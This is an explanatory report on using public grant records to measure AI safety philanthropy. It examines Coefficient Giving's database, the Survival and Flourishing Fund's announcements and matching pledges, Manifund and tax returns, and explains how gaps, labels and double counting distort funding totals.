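# Public grant records as data sources on AI safety philanthropy

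## How AI safety donations travel and where they leave a record

AI safety philanthropy is charitable giving meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research into making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control, for policy work, and for training people to do both. The field began small and has grown fast. Coefficient Giving, its largest grantmaking adviser, directed $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In a 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI staff expected to move around $1 billion in AI grants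 from Good Ventures that year.

No official register collects AI safety donations. The public can see only grant records, which are public entries showing that someone recommended, promised or paid a sum to a named or described recipient. The five usual sources are Coefficient Giving's grants database, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements, the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports and database, the project pages on the platform Manifund, and the tax returns of US charities and foundations. Money seldom goes straight from the giver to the person who does the work, and each source records a different part of its route.

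### One gift of $100,000

Suppose a donor named Maria has just sold shares in a software company and wants to give $100,000 to AI safety. She doesn't yet know whom to fund but would like the tax deduction this year, so she pays the money into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. Under the definition used by the IRS, the US tax authority, the charity legally controls the money once the donor contributes it, and the donor keeps the privilege of advising where it should go. The charity's annual tax return will include Maria's $100,000 only as part of a total, and her name does not become public at this step.

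Next Maria asks an adviser. One of the adviser's grantmakers reads some proposals and recommends Daniel, an independent researcher who wants to spend a year studying how language models represent goals. If the adviser keeps a database or publishes announcements, this step may create the first public record. The adviser also decides whether the entry names Daniel, Maria, both or neither.

The adviser need not handle the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of the organisation's staff work at two entities that make no grants. The grants they recommend come from a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organisation called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and the Good Ventures Foundation.

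The entity that transfers the money is the legal payer and may have to report the transfer for tax purposes. In Maria's case, the payer is the charity that holds her account, because it has owned the $100,000 since the day she gave it. That charity's tax return may therefore contain a second record of the transfer.

But Daniel is an individual, and most donor-advised funds pay only established charities. Manifund offers to solve this problem for donors in *Why self-fund your regranting*. Daniel needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project that is not itself a charity. The $100,000 goes to the fiscal sponsor, and the payer's tax return will list the sponsor as the recipient and will not mention Daniel.

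The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists five recommendations with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. One, for $1,311,000, supports Lightcone itself. The other four total about $1.2 million and support other people's work, including $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth. Someone who had only the payers' tax returns would see money going to Lightcone and could easily mistake nearly half of it for funding for Lightcone itself.

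In the last step, the fiscal sponsor pays Daniel, perhaps through a salary or a grant. The sponsor includes the payment in the year's expenses on its own tax return, usually without naming him. Daniel may thank his funders on a website or in a paper, and for some gifts that acknowledgement is the best available evidence.

### Three entries, one entry or none

Small changes to the route change how many records show Maria's gift. Suppose Daniel's fiscal sponsor is Manifund, which publishes a page for every project it hosts. The $100,000 then appears three times: on the adviser's list as a grant to Daniel, on the tax return of the charity that holds Maria's account as a grant to "Manifold for Charity" (Manifund's legal name), and on Daniel's project page. Each entry may have a different date, and anyone who adds them up gets $300,000.

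Funds that give to other funds produce the same effect on a larger scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants table has two entries from 2021, of $675,000 and $1,417,000, for gifts from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund also makes grants and lists them in its own database, so adding the two lists together could count up to $2.1 million twice. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, warns of such repeats in its table of annual giving, such as the grants that a fund called AISTOF makes through Manifund. It considers the overlap too small to change the overall totals much. That seems right for a table whose top row is $400 million, but the overlap could matter more to someone studying one of the small funds.

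A donation can also leave only one entry. Maria might have her own private foundation, hire no adviser, and send the money to a fiscal sponsor that publishes no project pages. The only entry would then be in the foundation's tax return, which would list the fiscal sponsor as the recipient.

A gift can also leave no public record at all. According to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, donors who take the organization's grant recommendations can have it handle payment or can fund the grantees themselves. If Maria followed an adviser's recommendation and sent $100,000 from her bank account to Daniel's, she would lose her deduction, no charity would have paid anything, and no public tax return would list the gift. Nobody else would know of it unless one of the people involved mentioned it. The total amount given this way is unknown.

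### Recommended, committed and paid

A grant counts as recommended once an adviser has proposed it, committed once the funder has promised it, and paid once the money has moved. Records differ in which of these stages they report, and the totals can differ widely between stages. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $34.33 million in recommendations for its 2025 round. By then, $6.15 million of that had already gone out as early awards made before the round finished. Another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn had promised on condition that the recipients raise donations elsewhere by a deadline. Almost all the rest awaited payment, and the fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants if they proved too difficult or slow to finalise.

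For a single recipient, the difference can be most of the grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, has an entry of $1,607,000 in that round, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. On the day of publication, the institute had received at most $215,000 of that total, and whether it later received the rest depended on its fundraising.

The stage also affects the reporting lag, which is the time between a grant's date and its appearance in a public record. Coefficient Giving typically adds an entry within a few months of making a grant, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, and sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tends to publish an entry before the payment. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* scheduled the main round's recommendations for September and payment before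 the end of the year. Tax returns are the slowest, often appearing more than a year after the money moved. A comparison of funders for the current year therefore mixes promises from one funder with payments from another and includes no data from tax returns.

Coverage is the share of a funder's giving, by money, that its public record shows. It is hard to calculate because the funder's true total is usually unknown. Tallinn is a partial exception. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in "endpoint grants" for 2024, meaning grants that reached their final recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds for that year, of $19.86 million and $4.1 million. If all of that money was Tallinn's and was paid out in 2024, the announced rounds covered about 47% of his giving. Neither assumption is safe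 (Tallinn mentions 2024 grants that were slow to disburse), so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the fund's announcements are a poor proxy for its main donor's total giving.

### Records by choice and records by law

Organisations decide what to publish in their databases, announcements, payout reports and project pages, and they can delay, merge or omit entries. Coefficient Giving says it lists the "vast majority" of its grants, which describes the number of grants but not their share of the money. It groups some similar grants into one entry. In rare cases it withholds a grant because publicity could endanger the grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Grants for political work are therefore probably missing more often than grants for, say, mathematics.

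Publishers also have reasons to show what they fund, and these shape the record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants other donors to join in. It uses matching pledges to attract them, and in 2024 it published a separate list of further funding opportunities alongside its recommendations. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, collects donations from the public and has to persuade donors. In the post launching its grants database, EA Funds said it hoped to increase accountability and show applicants what kinds of projects might be funded. With the change, donors lost the payout reports in which fund managers had explained their reasons for each grant. According to the post, those reports came out late and took time that managers could have spent evaluating applications. The database has only a short summary of each grant.

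Manifund publishes the most detail about its grants, including the recipient, the amount and the written reasoning of whoever chose the grant. Other funders can use that reasoning. *Why self-fund your regranting* mentions a review of AI safety research that began with an $8,000 Manifund grant, and a forum post about it then led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest. However, an earlier version of Manifund's guidance, from 2025, advised people with grants unsuited to publication to take them to other funders, and suggested the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Manifund's public record may be close to complete partly because confidential grants go elsewhere.

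Tax returns differ from other records because US law requires most tax-exempt organisations to file them each year and make them public. Public charities, which draw support from many sources, file Form 990. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, file Form 990-PF. A filer may not omit a reportable grant even if the recipient would prefer privacy. However, grants appear under the names of the legal payer and legal recipient, so someone looking for Coefficient Giving's grants has to search under the Good Ventures Foundation and several other names. The returns also contain little about the reasons for a grant.

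### The five records in late 2026

**Coefficient Giving's database** is by far the largest of the voluntary records. Each of the organisation's funds has its own list of grants, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 AI safety grants for 2025 in the public entries, worth about $400 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", organises applications and evaluations for wealthy donors, who then give mostly through donor-advised funds. Its 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. The table lists Moskovitz as a donor alongside Tallinn, who was the only funder of the 2025 round.

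**The Long-Term Future Fund** gave small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million. That total is less than a tenth of the amount in Coefficient Giving's public AI safety entries for 2025 alone. The fund's managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it. EA Funds' *Grants Database* holds 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across the group's four older funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will keep using this database for public grants and will report private ones only in aggregate.

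**Manifund** started in 2023 and had moved $18 million to 520 projects by November 2026. Of that, $5.64 million went through regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor or platform to award to others. The regrantors Manifund (2025) recruited each had $100,000 or more to give away, typically in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

**US tax returns** have no comparable total, because they cover every kind of charity and nothing in them marks a grant as AI safety. To find a grant, a reader has to already know the legal name of the payer or the recipient.

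| Publisher | Unit of entry | Stage recorded | Donor's name in the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | One grant, sometimes a group of similar grants | Grant made, so at least committed | Not as a rule |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One recommendation to one organisation or project in one round | Recommended | Yes |
| EA Funds, for the Long-Term Future Fund | One grant from one fund | Paid, though the database page speaks of grants "recommended" | No, only the fund |
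| Manifund | One project, which may have several backers | Committed; Manifund screens the grant before paying | The regrantor, yes; the donor behind the regrantor's budget, not necessarily |
| Charities and foundations, through US tax returns | One organisation's year, with a list of its grants | Mostly paid | The legal payer, yes; people who gave to a public charity, no |

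## The Coefficient Giving grants database, formerly Open Philanthropy's

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder, so any estimate of the field's income depends heavily on how closely the grants it publishes match the grants it makes. Open Philanthropy kept one list for all its causes, from farm animal welfare to AI, and anyone could download it as a spreadsheet. Coefficient Giving now keeps a separate list for each of its funds, going back to the start of each fund's work.

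### Five columns

The old spreadsheet had columns for the grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy on a data-sharing site, keeps the same format. A typical row from 2025 lists $3.6 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the title "AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)" and the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

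The database includes more than grants. Open Philanthropy described the list as covering the grants, contracts and investments it had recommended. Coefficient Giving still adds some contracts, especially those for "grant-like" purposes such as publicly available research.

Each row has one date, even if the recipient will spend the money over several years. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that copied many of the entries, lists a $28,675,000 grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The notes give a three-year term, but the date field holds only September 2025. Anyone adding up grants by year would put the whole sum in 2025, although it averages about $9.6 million a year.

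This distortion has grown with the size of the grants. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from about September 2026, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking described recommendations of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A chart by award date would show a spike in 2026 and might show a slump in 2027, even though both organisations would still be spending the money.

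A row can also combine several grants. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* lists two grants under one amount, $602,000, and one date, January 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* lists one amount, $1,167,513, for two other grants. Combining grants doesn't change the totals, but it makes the number of grants too low and their average size too high.

The amount column holds only one number per grant, which makes currency conversions and revisions hard to trace. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* entry describes an award of £1,876,458 for AI fellowships, worth about $2,344,072 when Open Philanthropy converted it. Comparing the dollar figure with accounts in pounds requires the exchange rate from the day of conversion. If staff change a grant's amount after publishing it, a new download shows only the latest figure, so a reader would need an older copy to spot the revision.

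The database has no column for the donor or the legal payer. The word "recommended" in many of the old summaries indicates that the money was someone else's, but readers have to check the payers' tax returns to find out which entity sent it.

### BlueDot Impact and the AI label

The focus area is the column most likely to produce a wrong total for AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI and trains people to work on its risks, received $25,649,888 in general support in June 2025. Good Ventures' separately published *Grants Database* lists this grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", not "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so filtering that list for AI would exclude it.

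Open Philanthropy's AI teams funded technical research and policy. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team funded organisations that teach, connect and advise people who want to work on any of several large risks, including pandemics. BlueDot's grant came under capacity building because of the kind of help BlueDot offers, although its subject is AI.

One large grant with a different label can greatly distort a total based on the AI label. As of November 2025, the twenty newest rows in Good Ventures' list were all from June 2025. Thirteen had the AI label and totaled $29.2 million. Three more, totaling $26.8 million, had the catastrophic risks label but were grants for AI work: BlueDot's grant, $954,911 for AI safety bootcamps run by ML4Good, and $227,000 for Successif's consulting on AI safety management. Filtering by the AI label would therefore have found only about 52% of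 the AI money in that batch. Twenty rows are too few to estimate a rate for the whole database, and BlueDot's grant is unusually large, but the batch shows that an error of this size is possible.

The labels are inconsistent for similar work. Kairos, which also builds up the AI safety field, had a $195,000 grant in the same batch with the AI label, while ERA's fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI had the capacity building label. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 also mentions AI work under a third heading, the forecasting programme, which supported projects to improve forecasting within AI safety.

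Adding every catastrophic risks grant to the AI total would overstate it. For example, the database lists the $602,000 grant for EA Funds' operating expenses under capacity building, but EA Funds distributes money to several causes. A careful count requires reading each grant's title, and often its summary.

The new fund lists have not solved this, because an AI safety training programme could sensibly appear in either of two lists. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work "outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds", with more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. But the fund's main subjects are AI and biological risks, and it pays for field-building and career changes. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page of the dedicated AI fund, also lists capacity building among the things that fund supports. The *AI Safety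 Funder Bulletin* combined the two lists, which captures organisations like BlueDot but also includes some grants that have little to do with AI.

### From long explanations to short entries

In its early years, Open Philanthropy published much more about its grants than it did later. It believed funders could do more good by publishing their reasoning, including their doubts, so that other donors could learn from it. It wrote about most grants in depth. When staff chose not to, they linked to a page explaining why they sometimes wrote very little.

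In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing detailed write-ups of grants by default, though it still intended to publish some. Its disclosure page gives two reasons for writing less about a grant. Explaining decisions clearly takes staff time, and grantees are sometimes uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy would want to share. According to the page, staff also wanted to be able to say little about a grant without making it look extremely unusual. Now that short entries are common, readers can't tell whether a two-line entry reflects a sensitive situation or a lack of staff time.

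Until mid-2025, most grants still had a page with a brief summary, though some summaries gave very little detail. The entry for a grant of nearly $1.2 million to the Safe AI Forum lists its purpose only as supporting the forum's work on AI policy. That is enough to classify the grant, but it omits what the forum planned to do, what Open Philanthropy expected the grant to achieve, and what other options staff had considered.

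Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million biosecurity grant to an organisation called Helena. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with their money and careers, thought the grant was a poor choice and wanted a fuller public explanation. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity programme, defended it as part of "hits-based" giving, which means making grants that will often fail for the sake of a few very large successes.

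Several critics accepted hits-based giving in general but wanted to know what success would look like in this case and why Helena was well placed to achieve it. One participant suggested that Open Philanthropy show any confidential reasons to a few independent people, who could then say publicly whether the grant seemed reasonable. Others replied that Open Philanthropy already published more than nearly any other large foundation and probably had a defensible reason for the grant that it preferred to keep private.

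The critics had the stronger argument on the narrow question of evidence, because a general policy of taking risks can justify almost any grant and so can't explain a particular one. The comparison with other foundations is fair to Open Philanthropy but adds no information about Helena. A database entry is therefore decent evidence that a grant exists but weak evidence of why it was made.

Coefficient Giving has since shortened the entries further. As of late 2026 it still publishes most grants within a few months, with rare omissions for safety, privacy or effectiveness, but it no longer routinely produces the summary pages. For some of the largest grants, its blog posts now contain more information than the database.

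### Good Ventures' copy and the end of the old file

Good Ventures' list partly makes up for the missing donor column, because it includes only grants that Good Ventures claims as its own. As of November 2025, the list had 2,289 grants and anyone could download it. Its columns are nearly the same as Open Philanthropy's, with the month and year of each award.

Good Ventures' grants list is a poor independent check on Open Philanthropy's database. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Cari Tuna. The list's entries repeat Open Philanthropy's descriptions, and Good Ventures said that the grants Open Philanthropy recommended also appeared in the latter's database. If both lists agree on an amount, they most likely have the same source, so an error in one would probably be in the other.

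The copy also has errors of its own. In four of the twenty newest rows, the organisation column contained a topic instead of the recipient's name. Sorting by organisation would have shown three grants, worth $1.6 million, to "Abundance & Growth", which is a funding area. None of the four was an AI grant. The titles still had the right names, so the title is the safer column to use.

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its grants database was almost totally redundant with Good Ventures' and that Open Philanthropy might retire it.

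Updates to the downloadable file probably stopped in autumn 2025, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Coefficient Giving says the summaries ended in mid-2025 but gives no end date for the file. As of November, Good Ventures' list had nothing later than June 2025, which could mean that updates had stopped or were just slow. Longterm Wiki's FAR.AI row is dated September 2025 and still uses the name Open Philanthropy, which suggests that entries in the old style continued for some grants after June. But the wiki created that row in March 2026 and cites Coefficient Giving's fund pages as its source, so the grant may never have been in the old file.

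Any copy of the old file may be incomplete for grants made after June 2025, so the fund lists are a safer source for those grants. Outside compilations such as the *EA Grants Database* may also be incomplete, because they depend on what the funders publish.

### Money from other donors

Coefficient Giving advises a growing number of donors besides Good Ventures. These other donors provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Coefficient Giving says their contribution more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, out of a total of more than $1 billion. The figures for both years cover all causes, with no separate amount for AI.

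The old database deliberately omitted most of this money. Berger wrote in a March 2025 letter that it generally left out grants from other donors because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit or confuse them with Good Ventures' grants. He said the database therefore gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work". If Coefficient Giving had left out every such grant in 2025, the database would have omitted roughly a fifth of the money it directed that year.

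Pooled funds were another exception. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning, combined $20 million from Good Ventures with more than $80 million from others. Open Philanthropy managed the fund but treated it as a grantee, so its database listed Good Ventures' contribution, while the fund's grants appeared only on the fund's website. A pooled AI safety fund run this way would leave a similar gap in the database.

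The missing AI grants are unlikely to be a random sample. By late 2024, Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks staff were advising more than twenty other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them within a year. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Good Ventures had also said it was not a suitable funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and staff regularly recommended such work to other donors. A study of the politics of AI safety funding that relied on the old database would therefore tend to undercount grants for right-of-centre work.

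The scope of the new lists is less clear. Coefficient Giving's publishing rule does not mention whose money paid for the grants. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the AI fund's page lists Good Ventures as the fund's only partner. This suggests that the AI list still consisted mainly of Good Ventures grants then, and that a donor who took Coefficient Giving's advice and paid a grantee directly would probably not appear in it.

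### How complete are the entries for 2025?

The obvious test of coverage is to divide the published grants by the amount Coefficient Giving says it gave. It says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". In summer 2026, the *Bulletin* counted about $400 million in public entries for 2025 across the AI fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund.

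The resulting coverage is 114%, so the two totals must cover different things. The second fund includes work on other risks, and the AI fund includes policy work, which Coefficient Giving's description of the $351 million does not mention. Subtracting one total from the other therefore wouldn't show how many grants are missing. If, for illustration, $120 million of the public entries were for policy and other work outside the $351 million, the remaining $280 million would be only 80% of the stated commitments.

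A broader total is a better test. In November 2025, two staff members wrote in a recruiting post, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025), that they expected "well over $500M" in AI and biosecurity grants that year, up more than 60% from 2024. The later post puts biosecurity at $65 million for 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million |
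| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million |
| AI and biosecurity together, from the November 2025 post | Roughly $300 million, implied by the growth rate | Well over $500 million, expected |
| Public entries in the two funds, from the *Bulletin* | No matching count | About $400 million |

Subtracting biosecurity from $500 million leaves at least $435 million for everything else, and the public entries come to about 92% of that. If "well over $500M" meant $550 million, the share would be about 82%. These figures are rough because the staff were forecasting with six weeks of the year left, the *Bulletin* rounded its count, and some of the grants may have used other donors' money. Still, they suggest that by summer 2026 the public lists covered most of the 2025 money but were missing tens of millions of dollars or more.

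The table also shows how much the totals depend on which categories are counted. For 2025, the stated AI and biosecurity commitments add up to $416 million, at least $84 million less than the staff's forecast. For 2024, they add up to $198 million, about $100 million less than the growth rate implies. Publishing delays can't explain either difference, because all of these numbers come from Coefficient Giving's statements, not its database. Policy grants and general work on catastrophic risks most likely explain the differences, so comparing the 2024 database entries with the $168 million doesn't show whether any grants were kept secret.

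### The claim that half was missing

A much lower estimate of coverage circulated in late 2025. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) had added up grants from several funders associated with effective altruism and found what looked like a steady decline since 2022. A commenter replied that, judging by another thread, Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

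Judging by its timing and subject, the other thread was probably Rosenfeld and maura's recruiting post. It appeared four days after Jacco's and contains the kind of total that a reader could compare with the database.

If that is the right thread, the claim was a reasonable description of the database in November 2025 but a misleading estimate of what Open Philanthropy kept private. The $500 million was a forecast for the full year, so it included grants that staff had not yet made. Many other grants were awaiting publication. Good Ventures' list, for example, ended in June, and a database that covers only the first six months of a year will omit about half of that year's grants if the funder gives at a steady pace.

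Later counts support this reading. Half of the $500 million, or $250 million, was missing at first, but by the following summer the *Bulletin* could find about $400 million without counting the biosecurity fund, so most of the missing half appeared late. Grants that will never appear make up part of the remaining gap. No public source gives their total, and the *Bulletin* says it does not know the amount of nonpublic AI safety grants.

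In response, Jacco revised the figures for 2024 and 2025 to account for grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published or never would, and added other funders. The apparent decline in overall giving disappeared. Jacco also warned that the new figures were no longer comparable with those for earlier years, which still came from published entries. Analysts therefore risk finding false growth if they correct only the latest years, or a false decline if they leave those years uncorrected.

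### Counting 2026 before the entries arrive

The delay in publishing grants affects much more money in 2026. Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI portfolio that year, and it committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Under its own publication rule, many of the August grants might not appear in the database until the end of the year.

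The number of entries is a poor guide to how far the lists have caught up. The AI fund's page had "480+" grants in March 2026 and "570+" in November, an increase of about 90. This increase is not directly comparable with the *Bulletin*'s 226 entries for 2025, because the *Bulletin* counted two funds and the grants have become much bigger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risks grants over $20 million date from 2026.

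Because the grants are so large, a few late entries can distort an annual total. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A 2026 total calculated before that grant appeared in the database would be short by nearly a sixth of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expected to commit.

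## Survival and Flourishing Fund announcements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements list grants it has recommended to its funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn. The funders occasionally don't complete a recommended grant, so the announcements are not a record of payments. They are detailed and appear early, whereas Coefficient Giving usually lists a grant after making it.

### How the S-Process arrives at an amount

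The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants through its S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The fund says twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, took part in the 2025 round. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve, called a marginal utility function, showing how much each additional dollar to that applicant would be worth.

Suppose an evaluator named Priya is considering a research lab and a training course. She gives the lab's first dollar 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $400,000. The course starts at 5 points and falls steadily to zero at $200,000. If Priya had $300,000 to allocate, she would give the first $200,000 to the lab. After that, another dollar would be worth 5 points in either place, so she would split the remaining $100,000 equally, for a total of $250,000 to the lab and $50,000 to the course.

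The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he would value each one allocating another dollar. Software combines the two sets of curves to calculate how much each evaluator can direct and where that money would go. An applicant's total is the sum of what the evaluators direct to it, plus a share from a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

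This method favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over applicants that everyone mildly likes. A large recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the whole panel approved. Evaluators can publicly disendorse a recommendation, which then gets an asterisk. Two of the 88 rows in 2025 had asterisks, and one, for $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, had at least two disendorsements.

### What the columns mean

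The 2025 table has columns for the source, the organisation, the track recommendations, the total, the receiving charity and the purpose.

The "source" column lists the donor, not the legal payer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses other donor-advised funds. A few grants go through Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs its software and operations. There is no column for the payer, so anyone looking for a payment in a tax return has to work out which of these entities sent it.

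The organisation column names the team or project, and the receiving charity is the legal recipient. Some rows have two legal recipients. For example, the Eisenstat Research Program's $593,000 was to be split equally between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor. The fund's lists can also name different charities for the same grant. For the Centre for Effective Altruism's $117,000, the 2025 announcement lists Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., but the cumulative table on the fund's front page lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA.

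The track column shows which evaluators recommended the money, not the subject of the application, because evaluators could support applications from any track. In 2025, six evaluators sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which concerns concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which concerns using AI to help the disempowered. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, far above the $2–4 million estimate for their track. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million in recommendations, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million.

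The purpose column nearly always reads "General support", so someone counting AI safety grants has to know what each organisation does. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified about 86% of the round as AI and 7% as biosecurity. The rest included work on fertility, longevity and forecasting. By that classification, about $29.5 million of the 2025 recommendations was for AI, and counting the full total would overstate AI funding by nearly $5 million.

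There is no column for the payment date. Each row in the cumulative table has only the name of its round.

### The $34.33 million in 2025

The fund's $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025 breaks down by stage as follows.

| Status at the announcement | Amount | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting payment, with no matching condition | $18.42 million | 54% |
| Conditional on matching donations | $9.71 million | 28% |
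| Already paid as Speculation Grants | $6.15 million | 18% |
| Awarded earlier as Speculation Grants, not yet paid | $0.05 million | 0.1% |
| **Total recommended** | **$34.33 million** | |
| Already paid above the recommended amounts | $0.59 million | |

Speculation Grants are early awards that let an applicant start work before the round ends. Applicants automatically request one when they submit the fund's application form. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the speculators, who approve the requests and can remain anonymous. Most successful applicants get the money within a month of approval, according to the fund, while a full round takes six to eight months.

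A Speculation Grant also guarantees that evaluators will consider the application. Evaluators can add applications without one, but more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Early payments are therefore routine, and they appear in most rows of the 2025 table.

The last line of the table above comes from seven recipients whose Speculation Grants were larger than their eventual recommendations. The fund didn't ask for the difference back, so it expected the round to distribute $34.92 million in total.

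This total is an upper limit for the listed grants because it assumes recipients claim every matching pledge. If recipients had claimed none, and Tallinn had completed everything else, the round would have distributed $25.21 million. The gap between the two figures is larger than many AI safety funders' annual budgets.

### Two entries with no new unconditional money

Of the $1,607,000 listed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. The other $215,000 was a Speculation Grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already awarded, so all the new money depended on the institute raising donations.

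Even the $215,000 may have been conditional. About $0.88 million of the round's matching pledges had started as Speculation Grants, and the cumulative table marks the institute's entire $1,607,000 as a pledge. If that is right, the institute may have received none of the money by the day of the announcement.

This was partly the applicant's choice. Applicants who opt into matching say how much they want as an ordinary grant before the matching begins, and they choose the matching rate and deadline. An entry made up mostly of pledges therefore doesn't show that Tallinn had doubts about the recipient. Palisade Research, FAR.AI and METR, which evaluates AI models, also had entries consisting entirely of Speculation Grants and pledges.

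The Center for AI Safety's entry understates its award by $144,911. The fund recommended $289,000, but the center had already received a Speculation Grant of $433,911, and under the fund's rules the larger award replaces the recommendation. The center therefore got no new money from the announcement. A reader who took the Speculation Grant as a separate gift might add the two figures and get $722,911.

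The cumulative table makes this harder to spot because it leaves out the Speculation Grants. It also seems to treat years inconsistently. In the 2024 round, evaluators recommended $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that had already received $480,000, and the table shows $480,000. For the Center for AI Safety in 2025, it shows the smaller figure, $289,000. This inconsistency changes annual totals by less than $1 million, but it could badly distort a comparison of one recipient's grants over time.

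### Matching pledges after their deadlines

Matching pledges were new in 2025. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a recipient can request its matching money after each quarter ends. It sends copies of its donor acknowledgements, the fund verifies them, and the funder pays. A recipient must qualify for at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter to be paid.

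Asking for a pledge can increase an applicant's recommendation. The software first estimates the value of an ordinary grant to the applicant, then the value of the grant plus the outside donations that a pledge would bring in. If the first value is 100 points and the second is 130, the software multiplies the evaluators' curves for that applicant by 1.3 and recalculates the amounts. A $500,000 recommendation that includes a pledge may therefore reflect less enthusiasm from evaluators than one of the same size without a pledge.

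Some pledges were also much harder to claim in full than others. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 0.25, so Tallinn would add 25 cents for each outside dollar. The centre had to raise $2,784,000 to claim its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000. The announcement's separate list of 29 pledges, which excludes those that began as Speculation Grants, totals $8.83 million. Claiming all of it would have required about $15.4 million in outside donations.

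A claimed matching pledge is poor evidence that the match attracted new donations. Donors can be foundations and don't need to know about the pledge. A recipient can even count a gift that a donor had already promised, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. For example, FAR.AI needed $2,876,000 in donations to claim its $719,000 pledge. One year's share of its three-year, $28.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy would have been more than enough, if the money arrived in time and FAR.AI hadn't excluded that donor from the match.

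All the listed deadlines had passed by the end of September 2026, but the fund's public tables still don't show which pledges recipients claimed. In mid-November, the cumulative table listed the 2025 pledges at their full amounts, with the same mark as before. Some claims from the final quarter may still have been awaiting verification, but the first deadlines had passed almost a year earlier.

Some recipients may report their results in fundraising posts or annual reports. Without those, a careful researcher estimating the 2025 total has to give a range or state what share of the matching pledges they assume recipients claimed. Leaving out the pledges would make the total too low, since the fund pays partial matches and several recipients had easy targets.

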